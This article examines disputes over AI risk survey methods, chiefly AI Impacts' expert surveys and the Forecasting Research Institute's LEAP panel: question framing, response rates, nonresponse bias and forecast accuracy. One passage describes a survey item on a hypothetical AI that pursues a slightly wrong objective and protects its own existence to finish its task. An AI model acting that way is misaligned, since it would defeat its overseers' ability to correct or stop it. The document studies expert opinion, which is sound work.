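# Disputes over AI risk survey methods: framing, response rates and question wording

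## The main surveys and the objections to them

Two kinds of survey produce most figures on how dangerous people think artificial intelligence (AI) is. Surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts of when machines will outdo human workers and how likely the outcome is to be catastrophic. Opinion polls record what the public fears and what it wants governments to do. Journalists and advocates of regulation quote both, and critics dispute the methods of both.

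The best-known survey of researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. Its most quoted finding is that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or something comparable.

Polls of the public have more varied origins, and news organisations run some of them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A month earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Other polls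 are commissioned by organisations with a stake in the result, such as the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

### How the ESPAI works

AI Impacts finds experts through lists of published papers, not by reputation. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and tried to reach every author. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 and sent each of those people a private link. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so that people with strong feelings about risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse.

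AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a trial that offered 1,003 researchers $50, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity, and offered another 1,003 nothing. The group offered payment answered at a much higher rate, and AI Impacts then extended the offer to everyone. When the survey closed on 24 October 2023, it had 2,778 respondents, compared with 738 in 2022 and 352 in 2016. The response rate (the share of people invited who took the survey) was 15%.

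No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. Some forecast the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Half of each group get fixed-years questions, in which they estimate how likely the event is by a given year. The other half get fixed-probabilities questions, in which they estimate the year by which the event will reach a given probability. Because respondents are assigned to versions at random, a large gap between the groups points to a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is put rather than what it is about. The design also leaves some questions with only a few hundred answers. Some readers have mistaken this for item nonresponse,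 in which people who have begun a survey skip a question or leave before reaching it.

The 2023 results appeared as a preprint in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper, which also covers 2022, in October 2025. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and put the full questions and anonymised answers online. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 round, but the critics' arguments concern the 2023 survey and its predecessors.

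### The extinction questions

Four questions in the 2023 survey deal with outcomes on the scale of extinction. The first, which went to everyone, asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause this outcome. The last was the general version limited to outcomes within 100 years. The table combines the 2023 figures from Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts.

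| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

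Researchers asked about the catastrophe resulting from loss of control of AI gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about it resulting from AI advances in general. This is odd, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the doubling suggests that the estimates are imprecise.

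The median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents giving such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

None of these numbers is an estimate of literal extinction. The three direct questions join extinction to "disempowerment", and the first offers extinction only as an example of something extremely bad. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 set of replies to critics, Grace explains that the team wanted to cover scenarios that would in effect end humanity even if some people survived. She concedes that it is therefore unclear how much of the probability belongs to extinction itself. She also concedes that there is some evidence the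 fraction is low, because some respondents wrote in other catastrophes and AI researchers seem to her to talk more about those. A respondent who answers 5% could put the probability of extinction itself anywhere from 0 to 5%.

Grace warned that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, and people do shorten it, as in the Washington Examiner headline *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more careful, citing the 38% figure with both the "e.g." and the condition about machines that outperform humans. But it uses the figure to support a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want) poses a significant threat of catastrophe, even though 62% of the respondents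 had put the chance below one in ten. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey's question to 241 language models, and cautions that their answers probably echo training data that includes published expert polls.

### Objections to the premises

Several researchers objected to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, soon after the preprint appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He said that some of them require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that, given this assumption, almost any answer can be used to support an alarming conclusion.

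This accurately describes only one of the four extinction questions. The other three mention only future AI advances or future advanced AI systems, so a respondent who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer them with a low number. If the assumption were raising the estimates, the question that contains it should give the highest figures, but it has the lowest mean and the lowest share of respondents answering 10% or more. This is not a clean test, because only that question asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may itself lower the figure for the worst one. Still, the 5% median does not depend on the assumption.

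Dietterich's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that he doubts most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts does not ask them to back up their predictions. Grace does not really contest this. She writes in the *FAQ* that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. But she argues that guesses can still be informative. The survey refutes the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential catastrophe. Policy also rests on guesses about the future, stated or not, and she would rather have those of a large, fairly well-informed group. Her first point is sound, but it shows only that many researchers are worried, not that the risk is 5%. Dietterich proposes funding research that assesses each risk and benefit.

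*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's views between rounds. Of its 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They have presumably thought harder about the question than the average conference author, but because they chose to work on risk, they are a poorer guide to what the field as a whole believes.

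Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He called the extinction questions baseless speculation because they specify neither how AI would kill or disempower everyone nor what the hypothetical AI could do and when. He thought this vagueness drew attention away from more urgent, existing problems. Grace replied that at least one survey should cover whether AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else, and that the different concerns together are a reason to be careful.

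Van Erven is mostly right about the wording. "Human inability to control" AI describes a mechanism only in outline, and HLMI, which is defined, appears in just one of the four questions. But van Erven's objection to leaving the level of capability unspecified is in tension with Dietterich's objection to assuming a definite one. A survey could address both by asking separately how likely HLMI is by a given date and how likely a catastrophe is if HLMI arrives.

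The AI Impacts questionnaire also described a specific mechanism, taken from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a capable system pursues a slightly wrong objective, pushes whatever the objective leaves out to extremes, and protects its own existence so that it can finish the task. Of the 1,322 who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 14% said it was not real or not important. But respondents did not say how much of their probability of extinction came from it. Interviews can come closer to linking researchers' concern to a particular mechanism. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers about AI systems that take over AI research, which 20 of them named among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The sample is too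 small to represent a field of thousands, and the academics in it were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading AI companies.

The survey also covered existing problems. Respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 71% thought the same of worsening economic inequality. Most headlines left out these results.

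### Objections to the venues and the funders

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, which she called the top venues for AI and ethics. AI Impacts had already expanded the survey from two venues to six in response to earlier complaints about coverage. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two venues held opinions very similar to those of the full sample, which suggests that adding the other four made little difference to the results. But all six venues publish mainly technical work, so the comparison cannot show how researchers who publish at FAccT would have answered. They might have given less weight to extinction and more to discrimination.

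The choice of whom to survey can skew the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect little progress in AI are less likely to choose it as a career.

Some researchers suspect that funding ties to effective altruism shaped the extinction questions. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to use resources for the greatest possible benefit, and it has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research in the journal paper. Scientific American lists Open Philanthropy among the organisations that promote effective altruism, and reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Nirit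 Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's work on AI, said that some people in the field resent the focus on existential risk because they think it crowds out other issues.

Grace's replies vary in strength. She told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI-driven extinction, and that opinion inside AI Impacts varies more than people think. In the *FAQ* she adds that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents to reduce bias, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that and then reintroduce bias to please a donor.

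All of this counts against the charge that AI Impacts distorted its results, and the public data and advance registration are stronger evidence still. It does not rebut the milder charge that funders' interests decide which surveys exist. If anything, easy funding for surveys about existential risk supports that charge. The questionnaire is less one-sided than the suspicion implies. It included a question that a team trying to create alarm would be unlikely to ask, about how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% of those who got it answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

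Someone who accepts the ESPAI's premises, venues and funders can still doubt its numbers. Experts' forecasts shift with the wording, by decades for questions about HLMI or FAOL. The researchers who replied may also hold different opinions from those who did not, which would skew the results (nonresponse bias). Critics of public polls first suspect commissioned polls and leading questions, whose wording or preamble pushes respondents towards one answer. It is also unclear why people who tell pollsters that they fear AI rarely name it as a priority. This is a puzzle about issue salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on.

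## How wording changes experts' forecasts

AI Impacts randomly assigns survey respondents to different question wordings. With hundreds of researchers in each group, the groups contain much the same mix of optimists and sceptics, so a gap of decades between their forecasts must come from the wording. This holds even if the sample is unrepresentative, because both groups share the same skew.

Random assignment can show which part of a question changed the answers only if the two versions differ in a single respect. If they differ in several, any of those differences could be responsible. The 2023 ESPAI contains a large effect from each kind of comparison.

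### Naming a year or naming a probability

The HLMI question has two versions. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years version, they estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions define HLMI the same way, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away in the first and 34 years away in the second.

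*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) presents the raw answers for both HLMI and FAOL, and the gap is already visible in them. The table gives the median answers.

| Event | Years until it is 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Probability within 10 years, 20 years and the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% (40 years) |
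| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% (50 years) |

Researchers asked to name a year typically gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked to name a probability typically gave it only a 30% chance by then, and a 50% chance within 40 years. Grace and colleagues do not explain the difference, which also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Perhaps people find it easy to name a fairly near year but hesitate to attach a high probability to any particular date.

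To get a single forecast, AI Impacts first fits a gamma distribution, a type of curve often used for waiting times, to each respondent's three points. For each year, the curve gives a probability that HLMI will have arrived by then. AI Impacts then averages these probabilities across respondents, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. The 2047 date for HLMI combines 1,714 responses from both formats, so it lies between the formats' separate dates of 2040 and 2057.

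Averaging the years would not work because some respondents wrote "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. By Adamczewski's figures, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) is about 784,000 years.

The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But the change over time is probably real, because even the format that produced later forecasts gave 34 years until HLMI in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. Changes between surveys that use the same wording are therefore more trustworthy than any single forecast date.

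### All tasks or all occupations

Experts give much later dates when asked about automating all occupations than when asked about automating all tasks. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers all tasks, by 2047, and a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers all occupations, by 2116. The gap exceeded 60 years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

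Taken literally, the definitions should give nearly the same date. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. If anything, FAOL should come first, because its definition requires only that such machines "could be built". Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know the cause. If respondents understood the two as the same event, the gap is a pure framing effect, but the questions also differed in other ways.

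One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI group had to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or other disasters. That could explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it. When Adamczewski reran AI Impacts' method, the chance of HLMI reached 50% in 2047, but the chance of FAOL did not reach 20% until 2051. If HLMI brings FAOL with it, the chance of FAOL by 2047 should be at least 50% multiplied by the chance that no disruption happens first. That would be below 20% only if the chance of a major disruption of science by 2047 were above 60%, and few researchers are likely to put it that high.

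The FAOL question also differed in what came before it. The FAOL group first forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing job that they expected to be among the last automated, most often one in computing and mathematics, their own field. Thinking about a job so hard to automate may have led them to give a later date for all jobs. But the combined forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers, made before the FAOL question, were already later than the forecast for HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task can do a surgeon's.

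Respondents may also have associated "occupation" with responsibility, judgement and dealing with people, and "task" with the narrow, measurable problems on which machine-learning researchers test their systems. The HLMI definition covers every task, so if respondents read it this narrowly, 2047 is a forecast for something less than HLMI.

The most plausible explanation is that thinking about particular jobs reminds people of obstacles they overlook when asked about "every task". AI Impacts could test this by independently varying the instruction, the preceding questions and the words "task" and "occupation".

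The survey also allows a rough check on the two dates. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they entered it. At that pace, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But a research area such as speech recognition resembles a task more than an occupation, so this method may miss the same obstacles.

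### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski thinks the survey should have one headline forecast, because readers who are offered two will choose one. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

His reanalysis gives the two questions equal weight. It also uses the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean, and replaces the gamma distributions with more flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. These curves fit individual answers better but barely change the combined result.

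| Forecast | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

All these figures are Adamczewski's, and his rerun puts the date by which full automation of labor (FAOL) has a 50% chance six years earlier than the published 2116. His pooled forecast also covers a much narrower span than the others, mainly because a median gives little weight to extreme answers. He has very low confidence that using the median instead of the mean is an improvement, and only moderate confidence that pooling the questions is.

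The case against pooling is that 2073 is a compromise between two answers that cannot both be right, and neither question produced it. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the date undefined or unstable. But he points out that AI Impacts already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle would have to report four forecasts instead of two.

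His most useful suggestion is to show how much respondents disagree. The middle half of the pooled forecasts for 2048 runs from 1% to 60%, and the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and 100%. An average of 50% can therefore come from two groups who are almost sure of opposite outcomes, with few respondents who believe the odds are even.

### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

Some wording changes in the 2023 ESPAI had little effect. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% or 10% in every version. AI Impacts also added work on biased AI to its examples of safety research for half of the respondents, but this did not measurably change support for prioritizing safety research. However, all the extinction questions asked for a percentage, and that format may affect the answers.

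In *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), a Forecasting Research Institute study, Ezra Karger and colleagues tested how the wording of a question changed college graduates' forecasts. When the graduates gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%, according to Yarrow Bouchard (2025) in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. In the other version of the question, they saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

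In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this undermines the researchers' 5%. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and felt they had to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they also meant minuscule risks. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and even if it is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable. Finally, if examples of rare events led people to much lower estimates, those who had thought hard about AI would presumably have come across such examples and lowered their estimates, but they give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

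Her arguments about whole numbers and the spread of answers are weak. They show that respondents were not rounding up tiny numbers, but people with no firm estimate may base their answers on the scale they are shown. The graduates also wrote 5%, not 0% or 1%, when they had to give a percentage. Her argument based on people who have thought more about AI is not decisive either, because worry about AI may have led them to think about it, as Grace and colleagues note.

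She is right that the lower figure is no more trustworthy than the higher one. A list of very rare events suggests to respondents that extinction is similarly rare. The test also changed the format at the same time as it added the examples, so it cannot show which change mattered. Among the other participants in Karger's study, superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters' figure is about a thirteenth of the higher median, 5%, but more than 50,000 times the lower one, 1 in 15 million.

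The researchers' 5% estimate is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but reducing it to 1 in 15 million would take a much larger wording effect than anyone has shown in experts. AI Impacts could measure the effect by giving a random half of its next respondents the "1 in X" version of the question.

### The LEAP scenarios

Bouchard mainly criticized a newer FRI survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected monthly forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

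Bouchard objected that respondents had no option for little or no progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. Respondents might treat the slow scenario as the least progress they should expect and shift their answers upwards.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied in a personal capacity that the "best matching" wording lets the slow scenario cover anything slower, and that other LEAP questions allow for much less progress. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI, added that respondents did not treat the slow scenario as requiring a lot of progress, since they expected only 28% of the panel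 to choose it.

Tereick's argument fails because the options may have influenced the answers he cites. Bouchard pointed out that AI Impacts could not have discovered the gap between tasks and occupations by asking only about tasks. Murphy's defence shows that a sceptic could answer the question, but not that the choice of scenarios did not affect the answers. He said that LEAP was running framing tests and would publish more on them.

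The other complaint was about how FRI reported the results. FRI announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous writer titotal showed why the two differ in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and sees a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it does not. The overall chance of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

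The same arithmetic applies to shares of the panel, and it can be used to work backward from an expected share to a probability. If 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" when progress was rapid and 20% would when it wasn't, someone who expected 23% to choose it would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. The real rates are unknown, so the real probability can't be calculated.

FRI's researchers defended asking respondents to predict the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas FRI can count the votes and score the predictions. Karger, who also works on LEAP, added that the question separates a stubborn respondent's own view from what that person expects other experts to say. Both are good reasons to include such a question, but they don't justify reporting its answers as probabilities. Karger thought the error had no large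 effect on the report's five main findings.

Bouchard noted on 2 December 2025 that FRI had corrected the wording. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction cannot show how respondents understood the question. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, had misunderstood it, and titotal suspects that many others did too. Titotal suggests asking directly how likely each scenario is, and adding a question about the panel that FRI can score.

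### Forecasts compared with events

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 ESPAI's short-term forecasts. The surveyed researchers had expected nine of its milestones by early 2023, and ten had happened. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities given and what happened, was 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers therefore got the number of milestones about right, but their predictions of which ones would happen were only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Levermore cautions that some judgements about whether a milestone had been met were subjective, and that accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

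The 2023 forecasts for mathematics have fared worse. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in 27 years, or about 2050. One example is any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Under the survey's wording, a system that receives a list of such problems must solve one "without more input from humans". The milestone counts as reached once one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system within a year if it chose to.

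An internal OpenAI model solved a long-standing mathematics problem in September 2026 by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If the model needed no human help after it was given the problem, the milestone arrived about 24 years before the date by which researchers had given it a 50% chance of happening.

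LEAP's version of the milestone was easier to meet, since AI had only to "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, and the most sceptical quarter gave it 30% or less. In LEAP's slow scenario, genuine scientific breakthroughs would still be almost entirely human work at the end of 2030. The Navier–Stokes proof took mathematics past that point within a year of Bouchard's objection, so in this field the scenario did not assume too much progress.

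Another 2023 milestone, proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, is harder to judge. Respondents expected AI to reach it in 22 years, or about 2045. The full wording requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and autonomously, and to come up with them itself. Proofs of famous conjectures do not meet the last condition, because people had already posed the problems.

One early success does not refute a forecast that allowed some chance of it, and mathematics may be an unusually bad miss.

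Still, an underestimate of this kind favours the fixed-probabilities format, which gives earlier dates. This support is only indirect, because the published milestone dates combine both formats. Anyone could score the formats separately using the public anonymised answers. However, each task has only about 250 answers, or about 125 per format.

The record is less useful for judging the forecasts about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), because neither milestone has been reached. Faster progress than expected makes the 2116 forecast for FAOL look less plausible than the 2047 forecast for HLMI, but success in mathematics is poor evidence about when machines will replace surgeons or electricians.

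## Whether the researchers who answered are typical

Random assignment makes two groups of respondents comparable, but both may still differ from the researchers who ignored the invitation. Whether respondents were typical became a public dispute in spring 2023, after Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the technology industry, released a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. They told viewers that half of more than 700 top academics and researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from future AI. The figure, from the 2022 ESPAI, also appeared in a New York Times article by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Harari, and in a Time article by the physicist Max Tegmark.

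In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt said it was false that half of all AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, 17% (738 people) responded. Of those, 149 answered the general extinction question and 162 answered the version about losing control of AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had counted 81 people who gave 10% or more, and Weiss-Blatt thought it a stretch to generalize from them to half of all AI researchers.

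The respondents are not the whole field. For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote only to authors at two conferences, and five in six of them did not take it. For scale, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found 165,226 different authors on AI papers collected from about four years of preprints. The 2022 survey shows the views of about half of its respondents, and anything about other researchers is an inference.

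The small groups are not a sign of bias, though, because AI Impacts chose them at random. The 149 and the 162 are not just the few who were willing to answer. Samples of that size have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is wide but doesn't skew the results in either direction. Weiss-Blatt also overlooked a larger group. Grace and colleagues report that 559 people answered the 2022 question about extremely bad outcomes, and that 48% of them, about 270, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

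Dropping out may have mattered more in 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey, than in 2023, when 95% did. But even if all 179 people who did not answer the 2022 question about extremely bad outcomes would have given a probability below 10%, the share giving at least 10% would still have been 36%.

### What a response rate can show

The nonresponse bias in an average depends on how many people did not answer and how much their opinions differ from those of the people who did:

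bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

The formula also works for shares. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If only 28% of non-respondents would have done so, the bias is 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points, and the true share is 29.5%. If non-respondents hold the same opinions as respondents, the bias is zero at any response rate.

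A low response rate makes a large bias possible but doesn't show that there is one. With 85% of the answers missing, the true share of researchers who would give 10% or more could in principle be as low as 6%, if no non-respondents would, or as high as 91%, if all of them would. Even with a 60% response rate, the range would be 23% to 63%.

In an online exchange about the 2023 results, a critic who had run surveys argued that response rates below about 70% raise concerns about nonresponse bias. Some medical journals set minimum response rates for this reason, and the critic cited those of JAMA (more than 60%) and the BMJ (more than 65%). The critic thought bias was especially likely here because researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

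Such minimums limit how large the bias can be, but they are a crude guide to its actual size. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, compared 59 studies that measured nonresponse bias and found that response rates predicted it poorly. Bias also varied considerably between questions within the same survey, so a survey could represent researchers well on timelines but badly on risk.

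AI Impacts' survey had a 15% response rate, which is respectable by the benchmark Grace and colleagues cite. That benchmark, a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and would predict about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. But it dates from the early years of online surveys, and even with a normal response rate, the results could still be biased if researchers' opinions about AI risk affected whether they answered.

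### How strong the selection would have to be

Suppose researchers who think an extremely bad outcome fairly likely were r times as likely to respond as everyone else. If they make up a share s of the respondents, their share of all the researchers invited is s / (s + r(1 − s)). The table applies this formula to the 2023 question about extremely bad outcomes. Only the published result is a finding by AI Impacts, and the other figures are illustrative calculations.

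| How likely concerned researchers were to respond, compared with others | Share giving at least 5% | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 67% | 48% |
| Equally likely (the published result) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% | 29% |
| 2 times as likely | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times as likely | 32% | 17% |

A ratio of 2 would mean, for example, that about 24% of the researchers who would give at least 10% took the survey, compared with 12% of the others.

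The 5% median is sensitive to who responded. It holds only if at least half of all researchers would answer 5% or more, and the share falls below half if those researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others. The finding that many researchers see a serious risk is much less sensitive. Even if researchers who would answer at least 10% were three times as likely to respond as the others, they would still make up about one in six of all researchers.

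Another participant in the online exchange thought a ratio of 2 or 3 implausible, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Response rates differed by a factor of about 1.5 at most between demographic groups, such as academia and industry or junior and senior authors. The participant therefore guessed that a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%. That seems reasonable, but a ratio of 1.5 in the wrong direction would also bring the median below 5%.

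The critic had little evidence of a larger effect. When Grace asked what gave the critic the impression that many researchers are unconcerned, the critic cited conversations with two computer science professors. Two professors are a far weaker guide to the field than 2,778 authors, even if those authors are somewhat unrepresentative.

### AI Impacts' checks

The neutral invitation and the $50 payment were meant to keep opinions about risk from affecting who took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Those who left could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

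Recipients might still have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. Before reminders, the response rate was 8–9% with every combination of logos. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she also changed other parts of the invitation.

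The answers would probably be very different if most respondents had taken part because they were interested in AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a nearly identical extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the ESPAI figure. Slightly different wording, a different answer format and two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but the paper also notes that the audience was self-selected.

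Only 10.3% of ESPAI respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the other respondents must have done so too, and the median without the interested group would still be 5%. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject, Grace found a median answer of 5% to the extinction questions, the same as for the full sample.

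This is good evidence that committed safety advocates did not produce the 5% median, but it does not rule out a milder effect among everyone else. People who have barely thought about superhuman machines may still be more willing to answer a fifteen-minute survey about AI if the technology makes them uneasy, and the effect would not have to be large to move the median.

Some researchers don't answer the survey because they disapprove of it, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't answered. Twelve people replied, and two of them included among their reasons objections to the survey's likely consequences, such as its use in campaigns to slow AI. Grace takes this as a hint that something like 10% of non-respondents might not have answered because of their opinions, though she thinks that figure is too high.

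The share giving at least 5% would fall only from 58% to 53% if 10% of non-respondents had stayed away for this reason and would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents. But twelve replies are very weak evidence. Grace acknowledges that someone who said they lacked time might have found it if the subject had worried them more. The response rate was also probably lower in 2024 than in 2023, since the 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents and, by Grace's estimate, tens of thousands of non-respondents.

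Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised the choice of venues, ignored her invitation in 2023. She told Scientific American that she rarely answers strangers' emails asking her to do more work, and she suspected that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to make their voices heard. Seniority had little effect on the answers about extremely bad outcomes, so a surplus of junior respondents would not have changed those answers much. Nobody has measured how keen the people who did not reply were to be heard.

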